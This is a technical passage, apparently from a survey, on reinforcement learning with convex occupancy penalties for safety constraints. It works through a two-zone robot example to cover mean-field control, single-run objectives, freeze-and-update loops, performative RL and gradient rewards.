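Björk and Murgoci give an example with a time-dependent charge. Their investor wants high final wealth with low variance, knows that later selves will reconsider, and so follows the equilibrium plan of the game between those selves. The same plan is optimal for an investor who ignores variance but pays a running charge proportional to the square of the amount in the risky asset, at a rate that depends on the time left. Björk and colleagues prove that every problem in their class has an equivalent standard problem of this kind.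 A safety designer cannot use the general recipe to find the equilibrium plan, because the recipe requires that plan as an input. The equilibrium is also the plan of an agent that keeps reconsidering, like the robot that scored $3/32$, whereas the designer wanted a score of $1/8$.

The lack of an equivalent reward also affects attempts to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, normally by assuming that the demonstrator maximises expected return. Under a fixed reward, such an agent would randomise between all its actions everywhere only if it were indifferent between them. An observer who saw the robot choose B with probability 1/4 from both zones would therefore conclude that it doesn't care where it goes, when it is actually balancing the benefits of B against a steeply rising penalty.

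Çelikok and colleagues give an example in which the inference fails even with unlimited data. A ship's captain can sail to ports with rewards of 10, 5 or 1, past shark-infested waters with a reward of −100. The captain is prone to mistakes and therefore takes a route with more room for error, to the second-best port. The model represents this proneness to mistakes as a penalty for departing from a low-effort habit. A standard method assumes that the captain maximises reward alone. Under that assumption, the true rewards would make the narrow path to the best port the only optimal course, so the method excludes them from the candidates it considers.

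## Can the recursion be restored by enlarging the state?

The Bellman argument fails because the reward for a step depends on behaviour that the current state does not record. A designer can repair it by adding that information to the state. The state has to be a probability distribution when the penalty is on average behaviour. If the penalty is instead on the visits one robot makes in a single run, the state has to include a count of them.

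### A distribution as the state

Imagine a planner who directs a very large fleet of identical robots. The planner doesn't need to track each robot, only the share $\mu(s)$ of the fleet in each state. At every step the planner issues one decision rule $h(a|s)$, which gives the probability that a robot in state $s$ should take action $a$. The shares at the next step are then

$$\Phi(\mu,h)(s') = \sum_{s,a}\mu(s)\,h(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

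Each robot moves at random, but in a large enough fleet the share of robots in each state changes predictably. For a single robot, $\mu(s)$ is the probability that it is in $s$, and the same formula holds.

Suppose the penalty at each step depends only on the distribution at that step. The average net reward is then a fixed function $R(\mu,h)$, and the best achievable value satisfies

$$V(\mu) = \max_h\big[\,R(\mu,h) + \gamma\,V(\Phi(\mu,h))\,\big]$$

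This is an ordinary Bellman equation with $\mu$ as the state and $h$ as the action. The maximum over continuations can move inside the bracket again, because $R(\mu,h)$ does not depend on what the planner does later. *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2024) describes mean-field control in this way, as an MDP whose state is the population's distribution.

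Gu, Guo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning* that the recursion also holds for a Q-function over pairs $(\mu,h)$, which a planner can learn without knowing the transitions or rewards. They also give an example in which the table for a wrongly specified Q-function converges to different values for different starting distributions of the population.

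For the two-zone robots, $R$ is $m-2m^2$, where $m$ is now the share of the fleet in B at the current step. The planner can reach any share in one step, so it should move to $1/4$ at once and stay there. That earns $1/8$ per step, or a discounted total of 1.25 with $\gamma=0.9$, so $V(m) = m - 2m^2 + 0.9\times1.25$. The best rule is to choose B with probability $1/4$ from either zone. The planner chooses this rule deterministically, and the rule randomizes each robot's choice of zone.

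Penalizing each step's distribution differs from penalizing occupancy. If the whole fleet starts in A and switches zones at every step, the per-step scores alternate between 0 and $-1$ and average $-1/2$. But the fleet's occupancy of B is one half, for which $F=0$. To penalize occupancy itself, the planner must also track the occupancy accumulated so far, which again evolves deterministically.

This extra record is enough to solve the two-step robot problem from the last section, where the backwards calculation could not start. Once the state includes $b_1$, the best last step is $b_2 = 1/2-b_1$, or 0 if $b_1$ is above $1/2$. Any $b_1$ up to $1/2$ gives the full score of $1/8$, and a larger $b_1$ gives a lower score.

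The shares become unpredictable when something affects the whole fleet at once, such as a storm that closes a street. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, build their general model around such common noise and derive a dynamic programming principle for it. The planner then has to average over the possible next distributions.

### What the distribution costs

A distribution over ten states is a list of ten non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If the planner rounds each to a multiple of $1/N$, there are $\binom{N+9}{9}$ possible lists.

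| Rounding | Grid points for ten states |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92,378 |
| 5% | 10,015,005 |
| 1% | about 4.3 trillion |

A Q-table also needs an entry for every decision rule. With two actions and probabilities rounded to 10%, there are $11^{10}$ rules, about 26 billion. Even the coarsest grid in the table needs about 2.4 quadrillion entries, while an ordinary Q-table for the same problem has 20. Rounding also loses some accuracy, because the robots' best share, 0.25, is not on a 10% grid, and the nearest points, 0.2 and 0.3, each score 0.12 instead of 0.125.

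Small problems are feasible, and *Numerical Methods for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control* (2021) illustrates Q-learning on such a grid with a planner who protects a large group of computers. But if the model and the starting distribution are known and the penalty is convex, the planner does not need the table. The future distributions then follow a single path, and the convex program over the flow constraints finds the best occupancy directly, with 20 variables for ten states and two actions. The full recursion is worth computing mainly when the penalty is not convex or common noise makes the path unpredictable.

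### Counting the visits in one run

Let $\hat d$ be the shares of time a robot spends in each state during one run. The occupancy $d$ is the expectation of $\hat d$, so a designer who penalises occupancy scores a policy by $F(\mathbb{E}[\hat d])$. A designer who scores each run separately and averages the scores wants $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d)]$ instead.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, turn this second objective into an ordinary MDP by making the whole history the state. The agent receives nothing until the run ends and then receives $F(\hat d)$. If $F$ depends only on how often the robot visits each state, the order of the visits is irrelevant and a vector of counts $n$ is enough. For a run of $T$ steps,

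$$V_t(s,n) = \max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s',\,n+e_{s'}), \qquad V_T(s,n)=F(n/T)$$

where $e_{s'}$ adds one visit to $s'$. A run of 100 steps through ten states has up to $10^{100}$ possible histories but only about 4.3 trillion possible final counts. This is the number of grid points at 1% rounding, because dividing the counts by 100 gives exactly those points. With two zones there are only 101 final counts, and a computer can solve the recursion exactly in an instant.

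*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) does the same for discounted problems. The enlarged state includes a running occupancy, to which a visit at step $t$ adds $\gamma^t$. This running total is easier to update than a stored history, but with a discount factor such as 0.9, different orders of visits give different totals, so there are still as many enlarged states as histories.

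### Same occupancy, different runs

For the robot's quadratic objective, the two scores differ by exactly twice the variance of the realised share $\hat m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(\hat m)] = F(\mathbb{E}[\hat m]) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat m)$$

Suppose the robot takes four steps and chooses B with probability $1/4$ at each one. A run with exactly one visit to B, which happens 42% of the time, scores $1/8$. Runs with no visits or two visits score 0, those with three score $-3/8$, and those with four score $-1$. The average score across runs is $1/32$, a quarter of the $1/8$ given by scoring the average occupancy.

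By Jensen's inequality, a convex penalty on the average occupancy is never larger than the average penalty on single runs, so if a designer looks only at the average occupancy, any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The inequality is reversed for a concave penalty, such as the per-step variance of the robot's reward.

All four policies below spend a quarter of their time in B on average. The last column gives the mean score of single four-step runs, started so that the expected share of time in B is $1/4$ at every step.

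| Policy | Score of the average occupancy | Mean score of single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a weighted coin once, then stay in A or B | 0.125 | −0.250 |
| Choose B with probability 1/4 at every step | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Cross from A with probability 1/3, always return from B | 0.125 | 0.069 |
| Repeat a cycle of three steps in A and one in B | 0.125 | 0.125 |

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche et al., 2022) proves a theorem that relates the last two policies. For any policy that uses the past, there is a Markov policy, which depends only on the current state, with the same occupancy. The theorem requires the occupancy to be finite in a technical sense, which discounting guarantees. The first section's formula for computing a policy from an occupancy gives this Markov policy. For the cycle, the formula gives the policy that crosses from A with probability $1/3$ and always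 returns from B.

Memory is therefore unnecessary if the score depends only on the average occupancy. But the theorem guarantees only that the average stays the same, and Laroche and colleagues note that two policies with the same occupancy can produce different distributions of runs. For example, the cycle visits B exactly once in every four steps, while the Markov policy made from it visits B once in 56% of four-step runs and either twice or not at all in the rest.

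### When the robot has to remember

The robot can follow the cycle using only a clock because nothing random happens to it. Suppose instead that wind determines its zone on the first of four steps, putting it in B half the time and in A otherwise. The robot must recharge in A on the second step and can choose its zone on the last two. A robot that remembers the first step can visit B once if it hasn't already been there and stay in A if it has, which scores $1/8$ in every run. If the robot knows only the time and its current zone, it can't distinguish the two cases after recharging, so it averages at most $1/16$.

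In *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (2023), Mutti, De Santi and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy that uses the history is always optimal for the single-run objective, while Markov policies are not sufficient in general. Santos and colleagues extend this to discounted problems. In some of them, the best stationary policy is worse than the best policy that changes with time, which is worse than the best policy that uses the history.

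In the recharging example, the robot loses because it lacks information, whether or not it randomises. One more visit, no more visits and a coin toss between them all score $1/16$. A Markov policy with a clock never needs to randomise here, because the mean score of single runs is linear in the action probabilities at any one state and time. Mutti and colleagues instead attribute the shortfall to randomisation, which a Markov policy uses to hedge against a history it can't see.

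### How large the error can be

Designers often train a policy on the average occupancy and then run it only a few times. Mutti and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let $n$ be the number of runs whose visits the designer pools before applying $F$, $S$ the number of states, and $L$ a limit on how fast $F$ can change with the occupancy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss relative to the best policy for $n$ runs is at most

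$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}}$$

This bound can be very loose. For the four-step robot, where $L=1.5$, the bound with $\delta=0.05$ and a single run is about 115, although every possible score lies between $-1$ and $1/8$. It is uninformative for fewer than about 10,500 runs. The policy that chooses B a quarter of the time loses only $3/(32n)$, which is below 0.01 with ten runs.

Small experiments are better evidence that the loss can matter. In one by Mutti and colleagues, an agent had to match an expert who spent one third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. This objective is much like a penalty for departing from a trusted occupancy. Over 12 steps, the policy designed for single runs matched the expert exactly, while the policy designed for the average missed in some runs. The examples were deliberately tiny, so they don't show how large the loss is in realistic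 problems.

Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference fades in infinitely long runs. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that this depends on the kind of occupancy. For long-run averages in a unichain MDP, the two objectives agree for any fixed policy if $F$ is continuous and bounded. With several recurrent classes, they can differ because different runs may end up in different classes.

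Under discounting, the gap can persist even when runs never end, because the first few steps carry much of the weight. With $\gamma=0.9$, the robot that chooses B a quarter of the time averages about 0.105 per run instead of 0.125. For strongly convex penalties, Santos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ when the designer pools $K$ runs. For the robot's quadratic penalty, the gap equals this bound.

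The agreement in unichain problems is also guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely long runs, and every real deployment is finite. For example, a robot that changes zone once every 10,000 steps on average has a single recurrent class, but about 90% of its 1,000-step runs will stay in one zone.

### Finding the best policy for one run is hard

With a convex penalty and a known model, optimising the average occupancy is a convex program. Mutti and colleagues prove that optimising single runs is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Santos and colleagues give a much simpler proof based on the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. An agent passes through one state per number and chooses whether to include it. The penalty is the squared difference between the agent's total and the target, so a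 policy with zero penalty exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target. This penalty is smooth and convex, so optimising single runs is hard even with a convex penalty.

The proof needs a new state for every number. If the set of states is small and fixed, the number of possible counts grows only polynomially with the length of the run, so the count recursion remains practical.

For larger problems, Santos and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the agent simulates many continuations from its current state and running occupancy, and explores the promising ones further. It never computes a policy for situations that don't arise. They cut off runs after $H$ steps, which adds at most $8L\gamma^H$ to the loss. For the robot with $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=100$, the bound is about 0.0003.

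They compared the search, with 4,000 simulations per move, against the optimal policy for the average occupancy. On two standard test problems, the search reduced the mean squared distance from a reference policy's occupancy from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.07 to 0.04. On a third, a simulated taxi, it made no difference. In a small problem that penalised the worst of several costs, like the peak penalty on danger sets, the mean penalty fell from 1.17 to 1.07. The method needs a simulator, and the running occupancy becomes unwieldy when there are many states. Mutti and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation, such as remembering only a recent window of the past or summarising it with a recurrent network or transformer.

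### Which objective suits a safety requirement?

When harm depends on the total over many runs, as with a large fleet's traffic on a street, the designer can apply the penalty to the average occupancy. The policy then doesn't need memory, and the optimisation is tractable if the penalty is convex.

With a small fleet, the best policy depends on whether the robots can communicate. Suppose four robots each make one move and the ideal is to have exactly one in B. If they can communicate, they can send one robot there and score $1/8$. If they can't, and all follow the same policy, each has to randomise. The best probability of choosing B is then $1/6$, not $1/4$, and the expected score is $1/24$. Mutti and colleagues prove more generally that runs that share information reduce to a single-run problem with a deterministic solution, while independent parallel runs can require randomisation.

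For a single deployed system, the requirement usually concerns the visits that system makes. Suppose a robot may spend at most 30% of a 100-step shift in B. If it chooses B with probability $1/4$ at each step, its average occupancy is within the limit, but it exceeds the limit in about 10% of shifts. Checking only the average misses these violations, so realised visits should be the default for such a system. The average is a reasonable substitute if the penalty is linear, or if the run is long enough for the robot to move between all the relevant states many times.

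Even $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d)]$ is an average over runs, so if the penalty is mild, many good shifts can offset a few that break the limit. If every shift must stay within the limit, the penalty must be infinite beyond it, as the log barrier is. Because the robot can always move to A, it can then follow its usual policy until its thirtieth visit to B and stay in A for the rest of the shift. If its moves sometimes take it to the wrong state, it may have to stop following that policy earlier, and the count recursion can determine when.

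## What does Q-learning find if the penalty is frozen and then updated?

The simplest way to keep using Q-learning is to freeze the penalty at the agent's current occupancy, solve the resulting ordinary problem, and then update the penalty to match the new policy. Within each round the rewards are fixed, so the Bellman equation holds and Q-learning works as usual. Any trouble comes from the updates between rounds, which in the two-zone example make the robot jump between extremes forever. Averaging stops the jumping, but the robot then scores 0 when it could have scored 1/8.

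### The freeze-and-update loop

The designer starts with any policy and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its occupancy $d_k$.
2. Compute the frozen reward $r_k = f(d_k)$.
3. Run Q-learning on $r_k$ to find an optimal policy for it, the best response.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy, and stop once the occupancy no longer changes.

The loop comes from mean-field game theory, in which each member of a large population responds to the distribution of all the others. In *Learning Mean-Field Games*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019) combined it with Q-learning for advertisers bidding against many rivals. With an occupancy penalty, the agent's own occupancy takes the place of the population's distribution.

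If the loop converges, the final policy is a best response to the frozen reward that its own occupancy produces. Such a policy is a fixed point of the loop, and in a mean-field game it is a Nash equilibrium.

For the two-zone robot, the frozen reward is $1-2m$ in B and 0 in A. If $m$ is below 1/2, the best response is to always choose B, so the next $m$ is 1. If $m$ is above 1/2, the best response is to always choose A, so the next $m$ is 0. The table starts from the best possible policy, which chooses B a quarter of the time. The last two columns show a variant that freezes the penalty at the average of all occupancies so far.

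| Round | $m$, latest policy only | Score | $m$, averaged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.625 | −0.156 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.563 | −0.070 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 0.542 | −0.045 |
| Long run | alternates between 0 and 1 | −1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neither version stays at the optimum, even though both start there.

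### When is there a fixed point to find?

If the frozen reward changes continuously with the occupancy, there is a fixed point, meaning an occupancy that is optimal for the reward computed from it. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) prove a discounted version of this result in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof relies on the fact that the optimal occupancies for any frozen reward form a convex set.

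The proof uses occupancies because a blend of two optimal policies may not be optimal. One policy may never enter a certain state, so it can take bad actions there and still be optimal. If the other policy does enter that state, the blend will sometimes enter it and take those bad actions.

If the penalty is not continuous in the share of time spent in B, there may be no policy that is optimal under the penalty it produces. Suppose the penalty is zero while the robot's share of time in B is at most 0.3, and 2 per step in B once the share exceeds 0.3. The best response is always B when the penalty is zero and always A when it is 2, so no policy is optimal under its own penalty. A designer can easily create this situation by writing a safety limit as a penalty that jumps at a threshold.

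Even with a continuous penalty, the fixed point may require randomisation. If the robot pays $3m$ per step in B, the frozen reward is zero at $m = 1/3$, and this is the only consistent share. The deterministic policies give shares of 0, 1/2 or 1, so none of them is a fixed point. (With the original penalty of $2m$, one of them is, because always switching zones gives exactly 1/2. Q-learning would find it only by breaking the ties in opposite ways in the two zones.)

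*Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) gives an even simpler example. Each person in a crowd chooses left or right and receives a penalty proportional to the number who chose the same side. The only equilibrium is an even split, but repeated best responses send the whole crowd back and forth between left and right forever.

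### Averaging stops the jumping

Game theorists call the averaged version of the loop fictitious play. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, note that it converges for a broader class of problems than the plain loop does. One such class consists of monotone problems, where, roughly, a state becomes less attractive as agents use it more:

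$$\langle d-d',\ f(d)-f(d')\rangle \le 0 \quad \text{for all occupancies } d, d'$$

For the robot, the left side is $-2(m-m')^2$, so the condition holds. Many safety penalties should satisfy it too, since designers usually want the penalty for a risky state to increase as the agent spends more time there.

Outside this class, averaging is less dependable. In Cui and Koeppl's experiments, averaging found the equilibrium of the left-right problem but not the equilibria of a rock-paper-scissors game and an epidemic model. Moving a fixed fraction of the way towards each best response doesn't work here either. If the robot moves 10% of the way each round, it ends up alternating between 0.474 and 0.526.

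After averaging, the designer must also turn the result into a policy the robot can run. The averaged occupancy is half staying in A and half staying in B, and the usual formula converts this into a policy that never leaves the starting zone. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives a robot that chooses its action by a fair coin toss at each step and spends half of every long run in B.

### Why the loop settles in the wrong place

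At $m = 1/2$, using B slightly less would raise the score by lowering the penalty on the remaining visits to B. The frozen reward leaves out this effect and is zero in B, so no change of policy appears to help.

Drivers on a busy road similarly weigh their own delay and ignore the delay they cause everyone else. Here, each driver corresponds to the same robot at a different moment. The robot treats the penalty as fixed in each decision, although its decisions together determine the penalty.

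If the penalty is $\kappa m$ per step in B, with $\kappa$ above 1, the fixed point is at $m = 1/\kappa$. This is twice the best share, and the score there is zero because the penalty cancels the entire benefit of visiting B. The averaged loop maximises $m - \kappa m^2/2$, whose derivative is the frozen reward, so it solves a problem with half the intended penalty. The next section derives the frozen reward that corrects this.

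Convergence is therefore poor evidence that the loop has found the best policy. With a penalty of $0.8m$ per step, B always has a positive frozen reward, so after one round the plain loop settles on staying there permanently. That policy scores 0.2, but a robot that spent 62.5% of its time in B would score 0.3125.

The result can also depend on how the designer assigns the penalty to steps. If every step in either zone gets the equivalent penalty of $2m^2$, the frozen penalty has no effect on the robot's choices, and the loop converges in one round to $m = 1$, the worst policy available.

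The fixed point may be what the designer wants to know when the agents are a real population acting independently. If a thousand companies each send one robot down a street and pay a congestion charge of $2m$ per visit, the equilibrium is a prediction of how they will behave. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics*, point out that such equilibria generally differ from the best joint plan, even when the costs and dynamics are identical. A safety designer who controls the whole policy wants the best joint plan. The paper also shows that a learner that updates its values and its occupancy estimate simultaneously can reach either one, depending on the relative speeds of the two updates.

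### When does the plain loop converge?

The standard proof treats one round as two maps. The first, $\Phi$, takes an occupancy to a best response, and the second, $\Psi$, takes a policy to its occupancy. A map has Lipschitz constant $c$ if its outputs never differ by more than $c$ times the difference between its inputs. With constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the two maps, a full round satisfies

$$\|\Psi(\Phi(d)) - \Psi(\Phi(d'))\| \le c_1 c_2\, \|d-d'\|$$

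If $c_1c_2 < 1$, each round multiplies the distance between any two starting points by at most $c_1c_2$. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a single fixed point, and the loop converges to it geometrically from any start. Guo and colleagues use the condition $d_1d_2 + d_3 < 1$, where $d_3$ accounts for any direct effect of the old distribution on the new one.

This argument fails for greedy policies. If the estimate of $m$ moves from 0.501 to 0.499, the robot's best response moves from 0 to 1, a change 500 times as large. Closer estimates on either side of 1/2 make this ratio arbitrarily large, so no finite $c_1$ exists.

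Cui and Koeppl prove that this is typical of finite problems with a finite horizon. A rule that selects from a finite list of policies can produce only finitely many occupancies, so as its input varies continuously, its output must either stay constant or jump. A jump rules out any Lipschitz constant. Splitting ties evenly doesn't help, because the list is still finite. The loop may still succeed if a particular run never crosses a jump, but the theorem removes the usual reason to expect success.

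### Smoothing the policy

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to replace the greedy choice with a softmax, or Boltzmann, policy:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}$$

The agent chooses almost at random when the temperature $\tau$ is high, and nearly always takes the highest-valued action when it is low. Small changes in the Q-values now cause small changes in the policy. A follow-up paper, *A General Framework for Learning Mean-Field Games* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2020), extends the approach from Q-learning to methods that improve a policy directly.

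A related remedy adds a bonus for randomness, $\tau$ times the entropy of the action probabilities, to the agent's objective. The best response is then itself a softmax policy, but with Q-values that include future bonuses. For the robot, the two remedies give the same loop. Choosing B beats choosing A by $1-2m_k$, so

$$m_{k+1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-2m_k)/\tau}}$$

This curve is steepest at $m = 1/2$, where its slope is $-1/(2\tau)$, so the loop is a contraction if $\tau$ is above 1/2. With $\tau = 1$, $m$ goes from 0.25 to 0.62, 0.44, 0.53 and 0.48, and converges to 1/2. With $\tau = 0.4$, it eventually alternates between about 0.14 and 0.86, and with $\tau = 0.25$, between about 0.02 and 0.98. Smoothing can stop the jumping, but the robot still settles at a score of 0.

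Smoothing generally moves the fixed point too, but not here, because the fixed point is already an even split. With the penalty of $3m$, the fixed point is 1/3 without smoothing, and a temperature of 1 moves it to about 0.43. This lowers the score from 0 to −0.12, while the best possible score is 0.083.

Cui and Koeppl prove that the loop converges at any sufficiently high temperature, and that the smoothed fixed points approach true equilibria as the temperature falls to zero. However, no single temperature is guaranteed to give both convergence and accuracy. For the left-right problem, their theorem guarantees convergence above a temperature of 1, and they observed it from 0.7 upward. In the epidemic model, the loop cycled endlessly at low temperatures.

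The hardest test used deep Q-learning on a simulated taxi service. The policy oscillated between two modes, and none of the temperatures tested gave both convergence and good performance. Most states in that problem require a specific action, so a policy random enough to converge performs very badly.

One way to reduce the bias is to pull the agent towards a reference policy instead of uniform randomness, and to periodically replace the reference with the latest result. In the epidemic model, an agent could then still gain 0.068 by deviating, down from 0.281. Another way is online mirror descent, which adds up the Q-functions from all rounds before applying the softmax. Laurière and colleagues note that this does not bias the equilibrium. With small enough steps, it would lead the robot with a penalty of $3m$ to a share of exactly 1/3, which is still twice the best share of 1/6.

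These studies usually measure success by exploitability, the most an agent could gain by switching to a best response while the reward stays frozen. Exploitability correctly measures distance from an equilibrium, but it is misleading for a safety designer. For the robot with a penalty of $2m$, the fixed point at 1/2 has an exploitability of zero, while the true optimum at 1/4 has an exploitability of 3/8, because always choosing B would appear to earn 1/2 instead of 1/8.

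### How much smoothing do the guarantees need?

The most recent result for long-run occupancies comes from Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*. Undiscounted problems have no discount factor to make the effect of early errors fade. Akbaş and colleagues instead assume that a fixed part of every move, with probability $q$, follows the same distribution whatever the state and action. Let $K$ limit how strongly the next state depends on the action, the current state and the population, and let $L$ do the same for the reward. Their loop is a contraction if $K < q$ and

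$$\tau > \frac{K L\,(q+K)}{q^2\,(q-K)}$$

The test case is a network whose users choose between a stable, expensive route and a cheap one that deteriorates under load. With $K = 0.2$, $L = 1$ and $q = 0.68$, the threshold is 0.793. At a temperature of 2, the loop converges in 20 rounds. But users then choose the stable route 47% or 48% of the time, depending on their connection, so the policy is close to choosing at random. The bonus for randomness makes up about four fifths of the average objective of 1.71.

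The condition $K < q$ is even more restrictive for the two-zone robot. Suppose that with probability $q$ its move fails and it lands in a random zone. The action then determines the zone with probability $1-q$, so $K$ is at least $1-q$, and the theorem applies only if more than half of all moves fail. The original robot always reaches its chosen zone, so the theorem doesn't cover it at any temperature. Its loop still converges whenever $\tau$ is above 1/2, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

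*Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms in Multi-Population Discrete-Time Regularized Mean-Field Games* (Aydın and Başar, 2026) derives explicit conditions for several interacting populations. Its convergence results for a single population need weaker restrictions than earlier ones. However, some structural assumptions seem unavoidable. Akbaş and colleagues cite a proof by Yardim, Goldman and He that finding even approximate equilibria is PPAD-complete without assumptions such as contraction or monotonicity. Researchers generally believe that no efficient algorithm solves every problem in PPAD.

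Theory and practice can also differ in the other direction. The survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) includes a four-room exploration task in which the softmax loop seemed to fail at every temperature tried, and damped updates worked only for some step sizes.

Solving a complete RL problem in every round also takes a lot of computation. In *Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2020) instead take a single policy step per round. Their error bound shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/5}$ after $T$ rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

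### When the environment itself reacts

The same loop appears when deploying a policy changes its environment. A recommender system can alter its users' habits, and self-driving cars can alter how pedestrians cross the road. Developers often respond by repeatedly retraining on fresh data and redeploying.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses this loop for ordinary predictive models. If the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, repeated retraining converges as long as the data's sensitivity to the model is below the ratio of the loss's strong-convexity constant to its smoothness constant, and this limit is tight.

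Mandal and colleagues extend the idea to RL, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities can depend on the deployed policy. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates, and performatively optimal if it does at least as well as any other policy when each is evaluated in the environment it creates. An occupancy penalty is the special case in which only the rewards depend on the policy, and a performatively stable policy is then a consistent fixed point.

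To make retraining converge, they subtract $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|^2$ from the objective. Like entropy, this term gives a unique best response that changes smoothly with the reward. With $S$ states, and occupancies that add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, they prove geometric convergence if

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ limit how fast the rewards and transitions change with the occupancy.

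This bound is much larger than necessary. For the robot with its penalty of $2m$, a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either zone, the theorem requires a $\lambda$ of about 128,000. With a $\lambda$ that large, the robot would choose between its two actions with almost equal probability, whatever the rewards were. A direct calculation shows that anything above about 0.09 is enough.

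Mandal and colleagues also ran experiments on a grid where one agent steers and others can override it. With $\lambda = 1$, retraining failed to converge when the others reacted too sharply. When they reacted more gently, it converged only if $\lambda$ was large enough, and larger values sped up convergence. With a limited number of sample runs, the learner ended up near the stable policy but not exactly on it.

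The distance between stable and optimal remains even if retraining works perfectly. In Mandal and colleagues' smallest example, there is one state, and the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$. Action $a$ earns $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ and action $b$ earns $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$, so the average reward is

$$\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\,(\theta - 2\theta^2)$$

The expression in brackets is the two-zone robot's objective, so its optimum is also 1/4. But $b$ looks better than $a$ whenever $\theta$ is positive, so the stable policy never uses $a$ and loses $\varepsilon/8$ per step. The robot uses B too much at its fixed point, while this agent uses $a$ too little, so a designer can't correct the error by always making the policy more cautious.

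For the general case, Mandal and colleagues prove that a suitable $\lambda$ leads to a policy whose loss relative to the optimum approaches zero as the environment becomes less sensitive. The bound includes a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-14/3}$, which is about 46,000 when $\gamma = 0.9$. It is little help in designing an occupancy penalty, because the designer makes the reward sensitive on purpose.

Later work has mostly made stable policies easier to reach. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the convergence results to linear Markov decision processes, a standard model of problems with very many states. When learning from samples, their method requires the deployed policy's data to cover the relevant behaviour well enough. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) deals with environments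 that take time to react, and includes a method that deploys the same policy several times before retraining.

According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work in this field used repeated retraining and aimed only for the stable policy, whereas the paper aims for an algorithm that converges to the optimal one. Finding the optimal policy is hard when nobody knows in advance how users or pedestrians will react. The designer of an occupancy penalty has an easier task, because the formula already determines how each extra visit changes the penalty on all the others.

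## Which frozen reward leads to the true optimum?

The freeze-and-update loop leads the robot to use B twice as much as it should, because the frozen penalty leaves out how each visit to B raises the penalty on every other visit. A designer can correct this by instead freezing the derivative of the objective $F$ with respect to the occupancy. This derivative, used as a reward, is the *gradient reward*, also called a pseudo-reward or shadow reward.

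For the two-zone robot, $F = m - 2m^2$, so the gradient reward is $1-4m$ in B and 0 in A. The frozen reward in B was $1-2m$. The gradient reward in B reaches zero at $m = 1/4$, the true optimum.

### Why the gradient works

Let $d^*$ be the best achievable occupancy and $d$ any other. The achievable occupancies form a convex set, so the agent can also achieve a point a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from $d^*$ to $d$. The change in the objective is approximately

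$$F\big(d^* + \varepsilon(d-d^*)\big) - F(d^*) \approx \varepsilon\,\langle \nabla F(d^*),\, d-d^*\rangle$$

If the inner product were positive, a small enough move would improve on the optimum, which is impossible. Therefore

$$\langle \nabla F(d^*),\, d\rangle \le \langle \nabla F(d^*),\, d^*\rangle \quad \text{for every achievable } d$$

Both sides are ordinary expected returns under the fixed reward $\nabla F(d^*)$. The optimal policy is therefore a best response to the gradient reward computed from its own occupancy, and we can use Q-learning to search for best responses.

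Nothing so far requires $F$ to be concave. Concavity is needed for the converse, that every policy with this property is optimal. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

$$F(d) \le F(d^*) + \langle \nabla F(d^*),\, d-d^*\rangle$$

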